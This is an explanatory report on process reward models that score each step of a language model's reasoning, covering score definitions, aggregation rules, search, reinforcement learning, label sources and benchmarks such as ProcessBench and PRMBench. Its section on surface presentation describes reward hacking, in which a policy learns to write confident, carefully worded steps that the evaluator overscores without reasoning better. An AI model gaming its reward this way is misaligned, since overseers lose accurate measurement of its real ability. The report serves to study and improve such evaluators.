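# Process reward models: how scoring each reasoning step directs search and training in language models

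## What a process reward model is and how its scores are used

A process reward model (PRM) is a model trained to score the intermediate steps of a language model's written reasoning. Language models usually write out their working on multi-step problems before giving an answer, and a PRM assigns a number to each step. The PRM is usually a second language model adapted for the purpose. Developers use its scores in search to decide which of several partial solutions get more computation. They also use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to write whatever earned a high reward.

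Much of the vocabulary comes from *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind study of grade-school arithmetic. A reasoning trace is the text a model writes between the question and its final answer. It consists of steps, usually lines or paragraphs. A prefix is the question together with all the steps written so far. The policy is the language model that writes the steps. Given a prefix, it assigns probabilities to possible next steps and samples one. When it is not being trained, the same model is often called the generator.

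The boundary between steps is a convention. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained their generator to put each step on its own line. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, split the text at blank lines. The choice matters because it determines how many scores a solution gets.

The PRM's counterpart is the outcome reward model (ORM), a learned evaluator trained on whether the final answer was correct. If the first mistake in a ten-step solution comes in the tenth step, an ORM's training data label the whole solution incorrect, while a PRM's training data can label the first nine steps correct and only the tenth incorrect. If a solution contains a mistake but still reaches the right answer, the ORM's training data label the whole solution correct.

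Outcome reward models (ORMs) and process reward models (PRMs) differ in their training targets. An ORM learns to predict the same outcome label everywhere in a solution, while a PRM learns from labels for particular steps. Human annotators can supply those step labels, or software can estimate them by sampling completions. An ORM can also produce many scores for one solution. Lightman and colleagues trained their ORM to make a prediction at every token, though they used only the prediction at the last one, and Uesato and colleagues trained theirs to make a prediction after every step.

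### From a question to a row of scores

Take a question $x$ and a solution with steps $s_1, \dots, s_T$. In the arrangement that Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, describe, a special marker goes after each step, and the PRM processes the marked text from left to right. At each marker the model computes two raw numbers, one for the word "Yes" and one for the word "No", and the score is the share that "Yes" receives once both numbers have gone through an exponential:

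$$r_t = \frac{e^{z_{\text{Yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{Yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{No}}}}$$

If the raw numbers are 2.2 and 0, the score is about 0.9. If they are equal, it is 0.5.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the part of the model that predicts words with a small network that has two outputs, one for correct and one for incorrect. Lightman and colleagues instead used the labels positive, negative and neutral. One pass over a finished solution gives all of its scores.

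Because the model works from left to right, the score at step $t$ depends only on the question and the first $t$ steps. A PRM can therefore score an unfinished solution, and search relies on this.

Some PRMs write a critique of a step before giving a verdict on it. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), calls these generative and the kind described so far discriminative. Generative PRMs usually need more compute to run, but both kinds take a prefix and return a score for its latest step.

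### Correctness so far and chance of success

Researchers use the name PRM for evaluators whose scores mean different things, and a good deal of confusion follows from this. A correctness score estimates whether all the steps so far are valid:

$$c_t = \Pr(\text{steps } 1 \text{ to } t \text{ are all valid} \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_t)$$

A success score estimates the chance of reaching a correct final answer from this prefix:

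$$q_t = \Pr(\text{the final answer will be correct} \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_t)$$

The second quantity is the chance of success when a particular policy continues from the prefix. Reinforcement learning calls this an action-value function, and *AgentPRM* (2025) defines its step scores that way. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) would reserve the name PRM for evaluators of correctness and call the other kind value models. Most people have not adopted this distinction, and this report uses "PRM" for both.

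The two can diverge widely, as in the problem of finding the remainder when $7^{100}$ is divided by 5. The quick solution is that 7 leaves remainder 2, $2^4 = 16$ leaves remainder 1, and 100 is a multiple of 4, so the answer is 1.

Suppose one policy writes: "$7^2 = 49$, $7^3 = 343$, $7^4 = 2401$, and I will go on multiplying until I reach the hundredth power." Everything in that step is true. It also leads nowhere, since $7^{100}$ has 85 digits and a model that multiplies them out by hand will very probably slip. Another policy takes the quick route but writes: "$2^4$ leaves remainder 1, and $100 = 4 \times 24$, so the answer is the remainder of $1^{24}$." That step is false, because $4 \times 24$ is 96. The damage is easy to repair, however. The policy may notice the slip and correct it, and even if it does not, $1^{24}$ and $1^{25}$ are both 1. With invented but reasonable numbers, the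 scores might be:

| Step | Correctness score | Success score |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply out the powers one by one (valid, leads nowhere) | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| $100 = 4 \times 24$ (wrong, recoverable) | 0.03 | 0.95 |

The first step scores higher on correctness and the second scores higher on success, and both rankings are right. The success score in the first row also depends heavily on the policy, whereas the correctness score should not change when a different model continues the solution. A stronger policy might use the fact that the last digits repeat in the cycle 7, 9, 3, 1 to finish in two lines, which would raise the success score.

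Correctness scores and success scores also change differently along a trace. Jia and colleagues label prefixes instead of isolated steps because they argue that whatever follows an error inherits it. Under that definition, every prefix that contains an error is wrong, so a perfect correctness score never rises. A success score, however, can fall after a bad step and rise again if a later step corrects the error.

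Real labels sometimes combine judgments of a step's correctness and its prospects. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first major mistake, and they counted both false statements and steps that a solver would have to undo to reach the answer. In Lightman and colleagues' labelling instructions, a valid step that made no progress could receive the neutral label, and the repeated multiplication above seems to fit that description.

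### Turning step scores into one number

To compare whole solutions, a developer has to reduce the step scores for each one to a single value. For example, the steps in trace A might score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, while those in trace B score 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7.

| Rule | Trace A | Trace B |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.072 | 0.343 |
| Minimum | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Last | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Sum | 1.8 | 2.1 |

B ranks first under every rule, although by very different margins. A small change to the traces can change the ranking under one rule but not the others. If A gains a harmless fourth step that scores 0.9, such as a restatement of the question, its sum rises to 2.7 and overtakes B's. Its product falls slightly, to about 0.065, and its minimum stays at 0.1, so B still ranks first by those two rules.

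Multiplying the scores is clearly justified when each one is the probability that a step is valid given that the earlier steps were, because the product is then the probability that the whole trace is free of error. The same scores also give the probability that the first error falls at each step, and Gadetsky and colleagues build their training objective on this calculation. For trace A, that probability is 0.1 at step 1, $0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$ at step 2, and $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.648$ at step 3. The remaining 0.072 is the probability of no error, which matches the product in the table. Lightman and colleagues multiply their step scores in this way, counting neutral steps as positive, and note that the method is slightly biased against solutions with many steps. For example, twenty steps at 0.9 give a product of about 0.12, well below that of trace B, even though each step scores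 higher than any step in B.

Taking the minimum avoids most of this. It scores a chain of reasoning by its lowest-scoring step, and it suits step scores that already account for all the earlier steps. Multiplying these scores would count doubt about an early step again at every later step.

Success scores need a different rule. Suppose a policy finds the key idea midway through a hard problem, and its success scores are 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. The solution is certain to be right by the end, but the product of the scores is 0.12 and the minimum is 0.2. Both rules score the solution low because success was unlikely early on. Zhang and colleagues argue that these estimates should not be multiplied, because they all concern the same future event and depend on one another. The last score already covers the whole solution, so *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), whose PRM estimates success,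 uses it as the score for the full answer.

The last score is a poor choice for a PRM that rates each step in isolation, because it doesn't reflect earlier errors. The padded version of trace A, for example, ends on 0.9 despite its bad third step. Averages are also common. Li and colleagues rank solutions by the mean step score, minus a penalty for steps where their model is uncertain. No rule is right for every PRM, so comparing two PRMs with the same rule can put one of them at a disadvantage.

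### Search: the scores direct computation

The simplest use of a PRM is best-of-N. The policy writes $N$ complete solutions independently, without guidance from the PRM. The PRM then scores each solution, and the one with the highest score becomes the output.

A common variant, the weighted vote, adds up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer and picks the answer with the largest total. For example, two solutions ending in 42 might score 0.5 and 0.4, while one ending in 17 scores 0.7. Plain best-of-N returns 17, which has the highest single score, but the weighted vote returns 42, whose scores total 0.9. This works only when a program can match final answers exactly, so it suits numerical problems better than proofs.

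Beam search brings the PRM in earlier. It extends several prefixes at once and keeps only the best after each step. In the version that *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* sets out, with 16 beams and a width of 4, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The policy samples 16 candidates for the first step.
2. The PRM scores the 16 resulting prefixes.
3. The search keeps the 4 with the highest scores and discards the rest.
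4. The policy writes 4 different next steps for each survivor, which makes 16 prefixes again.
5. Scoring, pruning and extending repeat until the solutions are complete or the search reaches its limit on rounds.

The search ends with 16 candidates, and best-of-N or the weighted vote chooses among them. If traces A and B were competing in such a search, A would probably look better after two steps and then drop out at the third, before the policy generated a fourth. Dropping traces early saves computation, but it also permanently discards any prefix that the PRM wrongly scores low, which best-of-N would have let finish. Which prefixes survive also depends on what the score measures, since a beam search guided by correctness would keep the prefix in which the policy multiplies out $7^{100}$, while one guided by success would keep the prefix in which it wrote $4 \times 24$.

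Prefixes similar to the best one can soon fill the beam. Diverse verifier tree search, which *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) describes, divides the search into separate subtrees and runs beam search inside each, so that it keeps several different openings.

Lookahead search is meant to make the step scores more accurate. For each candidate step, the policy generates up to $k$ further steps, and the search uses the PRM's score at the end of that continuation as the score of the original step. This takes roughly $k+1$ times as much compute as ordinary beam search, which is the case $k = 0$.

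Monte Carlo tree search, best known from programs that play board games, is more elaborate. It keeps a tree of prefixes and repeatedly picks a promising branch, extends it, estimates the value of the new prefix, and passes the estimate back up the branch to improve the next choice. By design, it also explores some less promising branches. A PRM can provide the value estimate. In *CMCTS* (2025), the value of a candidate step is the probability that the PRM gives to the label "positive".

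Li and colleagues use scores to decide how much computation to use on each question. Their PRM estimates both a score and how reliable that score is. If the leading solution's score is ahead by more than the uncertainty, the procedure stops sampling. Otherwise, it returns to a doubtful point in a competing solution, keeps the text before that point, and has the policy write new continuations from there.

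Search does not change the policy, so nothing from one search carries over to the next question. Search only chooses among steps the policy can already write. If the policy gives a needed step almost no probability, a better evaluator will rarely help, because the step will rarely be among the candidates.

### Reinforcement learning: the scores change the policy

Training alters the policy's parameters, the adjustable numbers $\theta$ that determine what it writes. The aim is to raise the average reward over the solutions the policy produces. The direction of change that does so fastest is the policy gradient, which the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) derives from the expected reward. Written as an average over sampled solutions $y$, it is

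$$\nabla_\theta \bar{R} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy writes solution $y$ to question $x$, and $R(x,y)$ is the reward. Training samples some solutions, finds the adjustment to the policy that would make each one more likely, and applies that adjustment in proportion to the solution's reward. The probability of a solution is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so a single reward for the whole solution pushes the probability of every step in the same direction. If a ten-step solution gets the wrong answer because of an error in the last step, training also makes the nine valid steps less likely. Working out which steps are responsible for a result is called credit assignment, and it is the main reason to use step rewards.

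Raw rewards are also a poor guide because they ignore how hard the situation was. A success chance of 0.4 is good news on a problem that the policy nearly always fails and bad news on one that it nearly always solves. Training methods therefore use the advantage, which measures how much better a step is than the policy's average step from the same prefix:

$$A_t = Q(x, s_1, \dots, s_t) - V(x, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1})$$

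The advantage of step $t$ is $Q - V$, where $Q$ is the expected reward after the step and $V$ is the expected reward before it, averaged over the steps the policy might have written. Training makes a step more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If the only reward is for a correct final answer, $Q$ and $V$ are both probabilities of success, so a step that lowers the probability from 0.6 to 0.4 has an advantage of −0.2. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes a variant, due to Setlur and colleagues, that measures each step's progress with a second, reference policy.

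Estimating $V$ ordinarily takes another trained model. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without one. For each question the policy writes a group of solutions, and each solution's reward $r_i$ is set against the rest of the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose one of the group's four solutions is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the correct solution gets an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6 each. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to this part of the update.

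When each solution gets one reward, all its tokens share the same advantage. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes both this method and a version for step rewards, which normalizes the step rewards across the group and gives each token the sum of the normalized rewards from the subsequent steps. Summing the rewards causes the same problem as in the padded version of trace A, and it can do real harm in training.

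In each round of training with a PRM, the policy writes a group of solutions, the PRM scores their steps, and the algorithm converts the scores into advantages and uses them to update the policy. Uesato and colleagues used the PRM less directly, by combining search with training. At each step, their policy proposed 96 candidates and the PRM picked the best, until the trace reached a final answer or 15 steps. They then trained the policy to imitate these traces, so that it would tend to produce similar solutions without a search.

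A PRM error during search leads to a bad choice on one question, but a recurring error during training can teach the policy to write the kind of step that the PRM overscores. The policy will then write such steps on new questions, even when no PRM is used. This is reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward without improving at the task the reward was meant to measure.

### Surface presentation

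One way for a score to rise without any gain in reasoning is for the trace to look better. Surface presentation means wording, length, layout and tone that can change while the logical content stays the same. Here are three versions of one step in the remainder problem:

- "$100 = 4 \times 25$, so the remainder is 1."
- "Let us proceed carefully. Since 100 is exactly $4 \times 25$, we can conclude with confidence that the remainder is 1."
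- "Let us proceed carefully. Since 100 is exactly $4 \times 24$, we can conclude with confidence that the remainder is 1."

The second step differs from the first only in presentation, and the third differs from the second only in one digit, which makes it invalid. An evaluator that responds to valid reasoning should score the first two alike and the third far lower. One that rewards presentation instead would score the second above the first, and might well score the third above the first too. Most real PRMs presumably respond to both to some degree, so a test should measure how strongly they respond to each.

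A PRM can respond this way even if its training procedure has no flaw, because it learns whatever features of the text predict its labels. If carefully worded steps in its training data were more often correct, it will learn to use careful wording as evidence, along with the arithmetic. For a correctness score, this is a shortcut that fails on the third version above. For a success score, it may be legitimate, since a policy that writes in an orderly way may really be more likely to finish well, and a score that reflects this can be accurate for the policy on which the PRM was trained. The score may become inaccurate under reinforcement learning, because a policy can adopt a careful tone much more easily than it can learn to reason better. Once every trace has that tone, the PRM still rewards it even though it no longer distinguishes good traces from bad ones.

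## How step labels are made, and tests against errors marked by people

A PRM learns to predict its labels, so the source of the labels largely determines whether its output is a correctness score or a success score. The four main sources are people who mark steps, completions sampled from each prefix, a second language model used as a judge, and the correctness of the final answer.

### Four sources of labels

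The most direct way to get a correctness score is to have people read a solution and mark which steps are valid, as annotators did for PRM800K, a large set of step labels collected by Lightman and colleagues. An evaluator trained on such labels learns what the annotators counted as an error, along with their mistakes and the limits of their instructions. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, note that PRM800K's annotators qualified by agreeing with reference labels a little over 75% of the time, so some of their labels may be wrong. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, note that the annotators stopped at the first error, so the data contain almost nothing about what happens when a model later corrects itself.

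Rollouts replace the annotator with sampling. In the procedure of Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, a language model called the completer takes a prefix and finishes the solution $N$ times. A program compares each final answer with the known one. If $k$ of the $N$ completions are right, the step at the end of the prefix gets one of two labels:

$$y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{k}{N}, \qquad y^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } k \ge 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = 0 \end{cases}$$

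The soft label is a direct estimate of the success score. The hard label records only whether the completer ever succeeded.

Take the remainder of $7^{100}$ on division by 5 again, where the right answer is 1, and let $N = 8$. With invented counts, four possible steps might come out as follows:

| Step at the end of the prefix | Valid? | Right answers out of 8 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
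| 7 leaves remainder 2, so find the remainder of $2^{100}$ | Yes | 7 | 0.875 | 1 |
| $2^4$ leaves remainder 2, so find the remainder of $2^{25}$ | No | 3 | 0.375 | 1 |
| $2^4$ leaves remainder 1 and $100 = 4 \times 24$, so find the remainder of $1^{24}$ | No | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| $7^4 = 2401$, and I will go on multiplying | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, five completions continue from the false remainder and end with 2. The other three recompute $2^4$ as 16, correct the remainder to 1, and reach the right answer. Because of those three, the wrong step gets the same hard label as the valid step above it. The mistake in the third row does not affect the answer, so the step gets a full score under both rules. The last row shows the opposite error, where a true statement is labelled bad because the completer could not finish the solution from there.

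Sampling also adds noise. If the true chance of success is 0.5, eight completions give a soft label with a standard deviation of about 0.18. If completions from a wrong step still reach the right answer 10% of the time, the chance of a positive hard label with $N$ completions is $1 - 0.9^N$, or 34% with four, 57% with eight and over 99% with 64. More sampling therefore makes the soft label a more accurate estimate of the chance of success, but makes the hard label a less accurate measure of whether the step is valid.

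Wang and colleagues saw this pattern when they marked 160 steps by hand. Hard labels agreed with the human marks 86% of the time at $N = 4$, but agreement fell as $N$ grew, which they attributed to false positives. Soft labels kept moving closer to the human marks as $N$ grew. The 86% was measured under favourable conditions, on the grade-school problems of GSM8K with a 70-billion-parameter completer. The published dataset also covers the competition problems of the MATH benchmark, and its labels were made with a 7-billion-parameter completer and $N = 8$. In the same experiments, larger completers gave better labels.

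The method appealed because of its scale, producing about 440,000 labelled solutions without annotators. The PRMs trained on these solutions did well by the standards of 2023. When a PRM chose among 256 solutions to each problem from a Llama 2 model, accuracy on 500 MATH problems was 44.5%, compared with 40.4% for an ORM and 39.4% for a majority vote. Using a PRM as the reward in training raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, while using an ORM raised it to 31.3%.

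A judge is a language model instructed to check each step. It doesn't need a known answer, and its labels, like human ones, mark whether each step is valid. An evaluator trained on these labels learns to reproduce them, so it also learns to overlook any kind of error the judge tends to miss.

Outcome labels take the least work to collect, and the simplest way to get step labels from them is to copy the label for the final answer onto every step. This amounts to a rollout estimate with $N = 1$, because a finished solution is one completion of each of its own prefixes. An evaluator trained on many such labels learns how often prefixes of a given kind lead to correct answers under the policies that generated the data. PRIME, a reinforcement learning method, derives step rewards from outcome labels less directly, and unsupervised PRMs are intended to need neither step labels nor outcome labels.

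Many projects combine sources of labels. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes one system that uses human annotators only for steps where the automatic signals are uncertain, and another that takes its labels from formal verification software. Formal checking doesn't depend on chance in the completer's results or on the judge's assessment, but it works only for problems that can be stated formally.

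### ProcessBench: find the first wrong step

To compare these sources, researchers need solutions in which people have located the errors. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) assembled 3,400 of them in *ProcessBench*. The problems come from GSM8K, MATH and two collections of harder competition problems, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families generated the solutions. These models break lines in very different places, so another model re-divided each solution into steps of similar size. The team then drew equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers.

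The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and had to pass an examination before they started. For each solution, they marked the earliest error or declared the solution free of errors. An error could be a miscalculation, an invalid deduction, a misunderstood concept or a missing justification. They stopped at the first error because later steps are hard to classify. For example, algebra done correctly on a wrong value of $x$ is valid in itself but useless for solving the problem.

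Three annotators marked each solution in ProcessBench. They had reference solutions, because without them they hesitated over the hardest problems. If the three disagreed, the team added a fourth annotator and then a fifth, and it dropped the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three of the five agreed. Among the solutions it kept, the first three annotators all agreed on only 48% of those from Omni-MATH that contained an error. The dropped solutions probably include some of the errors that were hardest to judge, so ProcessBench may be somewhat easier than the full set of solutions it was drawn from.

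An evaluator gets two accuracies on each of the four subsets. One, $a_{\text{err}}$, is the share of flawed solutions in which it names exactly the right step. The other, $a_{\text{ok}}$, is the share of sound solutions that it passes. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\, a_{\text{err}}\, a_{\text{ok}}}{a_{\text{err}} + a_{\text{ok}}}$$

This score differs from the usual F1, which combines precision and recall. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so an evaluator gains little by approving everything. One that finds 4% of the errors on Omni-MATH and passes 95% of the sound solutions scores 7.7, although its plain average would be almost 50. The overall score is the mean over the four subsets. A PRM that outputs a number also needs a threshold below which a step counts as wrong, and the team chose the one that worked best on GSM8K.

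The marking also gave a direct measurement of trace error, the share of solutions with a correct final answer that contain at least one wrong step. It was 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, the hardest subset. These rates are for open models of 2024, and stronger models may do better, but they show that a correct final answer can be a poor label for whether the steps are valid. The low rate on GSM8K also matters for interpreting the 86% agreement in *Math-Shepherd*, which was measured on that dataset.

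### The same test with different labels

Zhang and colleagues, an Alibaba team that includes some of the people who made ProcessBench, trained PRMs on labels from three of the four sources. They tested each PRM on ProcessBench and measured the average accuracy of its best-of-8 choices across seven benchmarks.

| Source of labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
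| Rollouts, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, the team's own data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Judge, same solutions as the row above | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human marking, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The PRM trained on human labels detected errors best overall, even though its dataset was the smallest. Its advantage was largest on problems harder than any in PRM800K. On Omni-MATH it scored 44.3, while the PRM trained on the team's own rollouts scored 19.8. On GSM8K the PRM trained on rollouts scored higher, 74.0 to 68.2.

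The middle two rows are the cleanest comparison because only their labels differ. The human row also differs in who wrote the solutions, so some of its lead may come from the solutions rather than the labels. The four score nearly the same on best-of-8, and all score below plain majority voting, which got 66.2.

On error-free OlympiadBench solutions, the PRM trained on the team's own rollouts wrongly reported an error more than half the time, compared with 3% for the PRM trained on the judge's labels. This is probably because a PRM trained on rollouts estimates the chance of finishing correctly. On a hard problem that chance is low even after a string of valid steps, so the score can fall below the threshold and be counted as an error. ProcessBench tests how well a PRM finds incorrect steps, so a poor result on it does not show that the PRM estimates success badly.

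Zhang and colleagues then filtered the 860,000 samples, keeping only the solutions where the rollouts and the judge agreed on the location of the first error, which was about 40% of them. A PRM trained on these did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all of the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on all of the rollout labels. The filter removes many of the cases in the table of worked examples. If the judge marks the false remainder in the second row as an error, for example, it disagrees with that row's hard label of 1, and the filter would remove the solution.

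Hard and soft labels gave similar results on 3 million unfiltered samples, but hard labels did clearly better on the 1.5 million left after filtering. The team also tried stricter hard labels, which required more than one of the eight completions to succeed, and results got worse as the required number rose. Accepting a wrong step because of one lucky completion seems to do less harm than marking a valid step on a hard problem as wrong. The models the team released, trained on filtered hard labels, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench at 7 billion parameters and 78.3 at 72 billion. In best-of-8 they scored 67.6 and 69.3, both above the majority vote.

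Zhang and colleagues also found that PRMs drift towards judging the final answer. In four earlier public PRMs, the lowest score in a solution fell on the last step more than 40% of the time. The last step usually states the answer, and under the product and minimum rules the lowest score has the most influence on a solution's rank. These PRMs were therefore choosing solutions largely by their final answers. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to developers tuning PRMs for best-of-N, which gives no extra credit for sound reasoning. Part of the pattern may not be a flaw, because a success score should drop sharply once a solution states a wrong answer and has no steps left to correct it.

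The drift matters most for solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, of which ProcessBench contains 521. On average across the subsets, the PRM trained on PRM800K located the error in 38% of them, one trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data in 4%, and the two filtered models in 54% and 58%. Best-of-N evaluation cannot measure this difference because it counts all these solutions as correct.

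### PRMBench: errors inserted on purpose

ProcessBench does not show which kinds of error a PRM misses. To test this, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBench* by having GPT-4o rewrite fully correct solutions from PRM800K, adding a specified type of error to each. The benchmark has 6,216 problems with 83,456 step labels in nine categories. The errors include falsehoods, contradictions between steps, theorems applied outside their domain, missing conditions, false statements made with great confidence, redundant steps and circular reasoning. The last category contains only correct solutions, to check that an evaluator accepts more than one way to reach an answer. Five volunteers inspected a tenth of the data and found the changes correct in over 92% of cases.

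The main measure, PRMScore, is a weighted sum of two standard F1 scores, one for recognising valid steps and one for faulty steps. Random guessing scores 50, and people scored 83.8. The best models in early 2025 were o1-mini and a reasoning version of Gemini 2.0, which both scored 68.8, though o1-mini was tested on a subset of 394 problems. The best dedicated PRM, the 72-billion-parameter model of Zhang and colleagues, scored 68.2.

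On PRMBench, several PRMs were biased towards marking steps as correct. One correctly classified 95% of valid steps but only 13% of faulty ones. Redundancy was the weakest category for many PRMs, and the best dedicated PRM scored 50.4 on it, which is chance level. This is partly because PRMBench counts passing a redundant step as a failure, although such steps are usually true and a perfect correctness score would pass them. The category for confident falsehoods does not isolate the effect of tone, because it doesn't include the same falsehoods stated neutrally. Researchers built PRM-BiasBench to make comparisons of that sort.

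Song and colleagues also ranked seven PRMs by PRMScore and by best-of-8, and the two rankings were almost unrelated (rank correlation −0.05). However, the best-of-8 results all lay between 72.7% and 75.1%, too close to rank the PRMs reliably. The low correlation is therefore better evidence that best-of-8 does not separate PRMs well than that error detection is irrelevant to choosing solutions.

### Designs from 2025 and 2026

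Later work has mostly tried to get the quality of human labels without paying for many of them.

One approach uses generative PRMs, for which *ScalePRM* (2025) describes two output formats. The model either lists a verdict for each step or writes a rationale before each verdict, which gives it room to redo a calculation. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) introduces ThinkPRM, a language model that writes out its checks. It was fine-tuned on synthetic checks using as few as 8,000 step labels, about 1% of PRM800K. It did substantially better than a judge that was only prompted, and it also beat discriminative PRMs trained on orders of magnitude more labels.

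A plausible explanation is that language models can already check algebra and need only a little training to do so consistently. The ProcessBench results also support this. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model that generates long reasoning before answering, scored 71.5 as a prompted judge, while the ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size scored 49.3.

Jia and colleagues use only outcome labels, but try to learn which step deserves the blame. Their evaluator gives each prefix a probability $p_t$ that it contains an error. Training needs one number for the whole solution to compare with the outcome label, and they form it as a weighted sum:

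$$\hat{p} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_{j} e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

Prefixes with high error probabilities get more weight, and the constant $\alpha$ controls how much more. With error probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the sum is 0.45 when $\alpha = 1$ and 0.76 when $\alpha = 0.2$. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, the sum approaches the maximum, 0.8, which fits the idea that one wrong step spoils a solution. When the team trained with the maximum itself, the evaluator collapsed into an ORM, because the last prefix contains the whole solution and the model could satisfy the training objective by judging only that prefix. The weighted sum prevents this by giving every prefix some influence.

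A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way on the *Math-Shepherd* solutions, without the rollout labels, reached an F1 of 40.2 on ProcessBench. The same base model reached 27.8 when trained on the rollout labels, and the best rival method reached 38.1. The team picked $\alpha$ using the MATH part of ProcessBench, which gives the method a slight advantage there. On Omni-MATH, the hardest part, the model scored 19.9, below the rival's 24.5.

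In a further experiment, the team merged the human step labels from PRM800K into one label per solution, so that the model learned only whether each solution contained an error somewhere. With a well-chosen $\alpha$, the result nearly matched a model trained on every step label, so losing the location of the errors did little harm in that setting. In practice, more of the remaining weakness probably comes from using a right answer as a stand-in for a valid solution, which trace error makes unreliable.

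Gan and colleagues combine a small number of human labels with many outcome labels, and they allow for recovery. Under the definition that Jia and colleagues use, a prefix with an error in it stays wrong for good. Here, a prefix counts as valid if it contains no *unresolved* error. For each step the model predicts a break probability $b_t$, the chance that the step spoils a valid state, and a repair probability $\rho_t$, the chance that it fixes a spoiled one. The score $c_t$ then follows from the one before:

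$$c_t = c_{t-1}(1 - b_t) + (1 - c_{t-1})\,\rho_t, \qquad c_0 = 1$$

Suppose the break probabilities for three steps are 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05, and the repair probabilities are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.8. The score is 0.95 after the first step, falls to about 0.10 after the bad second step, and rises to 0.81 when the third step corrects the error. If repair were impossible, the score would be the running product of $1 - b_t$ and would finish at 0.09.

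Human labels train the scores at individual steps. Outcome labels train only the last score, but because that score depends on every earlier break and repair, the training signal passes back through all of them. The team used a fifth of PRM800K and three outcome-labelled solutions for each human-labelled one, after a judge had removed doubtful cases. Their 4-billion-parameter model scored 65.8 on ProcessBench, compared with 58.3 from the human labels alone and 56.2 from the outcome labels alone. Stopping the outcome signal from passing back to earlier steps lowered the score by 4.0 points. Removing repair lowered it by just 1.3 points, perhaps partly because ProcessBench tests only whether a model finds the first error, not whether it notices a recovery.

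Pisano and Navigli avoid both annotators and sampling by choosing problems in which software can work out the value of every step. In a planning problem, such as the Tower of Hanoi or stacking blocks, a formal description fixes the starting state, the goal and the moves allowed. A planning program finds a shortest solution. The method follows that solution and, at each state, also tries random moves, which it grades on a five-point scale:

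| Move | Reward |
|---|---|
| Breaks the rules | 0 |
| Legal, but the goal can no longer be reached | 0.25 |
| Forces a return to an earlier state | 0.5 |
| Legal, but longer than necessary | 0.75 |
| On a shortest route | 1 |

Templates turn the moves into English sentences. The dataset has about 985,000 steps from 14,714 problems. Its labels are exact, but they combine whether a move is valid with how well it serves the goal. A move that breaks the rules is labeled invalid, and the levels above that rank legal moves by how well they serve the goal.

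Adding planning steps to the training data helped less when the evaluator was already good. F1 on ProcessBench rose from 30.4 to 44.0 with the *Math-Shepherd* data, from 60.6 to 62.9 with PRM800K, and from 73.5 to 73.6 for the filtered 7-billion-parameter model of Zhang and colleagues. Pisano and Navigli report an average improvement of 13.4%, but this is a mean of relative gains, and most of it comes from the *Math-Shepherd* result. The added steps also enlarge the training set, which alone may explain some of the effect. The filtered model gained more outside mathematics, rising from 32.8 to 35.9 on MR-Ben, a benchmark that includes biology, medicine and logic.

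The table below gives ProcessBench scores for different kinds of evaluators. In the last two rows, the model was prompted to act as an evaluator without being trained as one.

| Evaluator | Labels | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, 7B (2026) | Outcomes | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B with PRM800K (2024) | Human | 56.5 |
| Gan and colleagues, 4B (2026) | Some human, many outcomes | 65.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 7B (2025) | Rollouts and judge in agreement | 73.5 |
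| The same model with planning data (2026) | As above, plus a planner | 73.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 72B (2025) | Rollouts and judge in agreement | 78.3 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | None | 61.9 |
| o1-mini (2024) | None | 87.9 |

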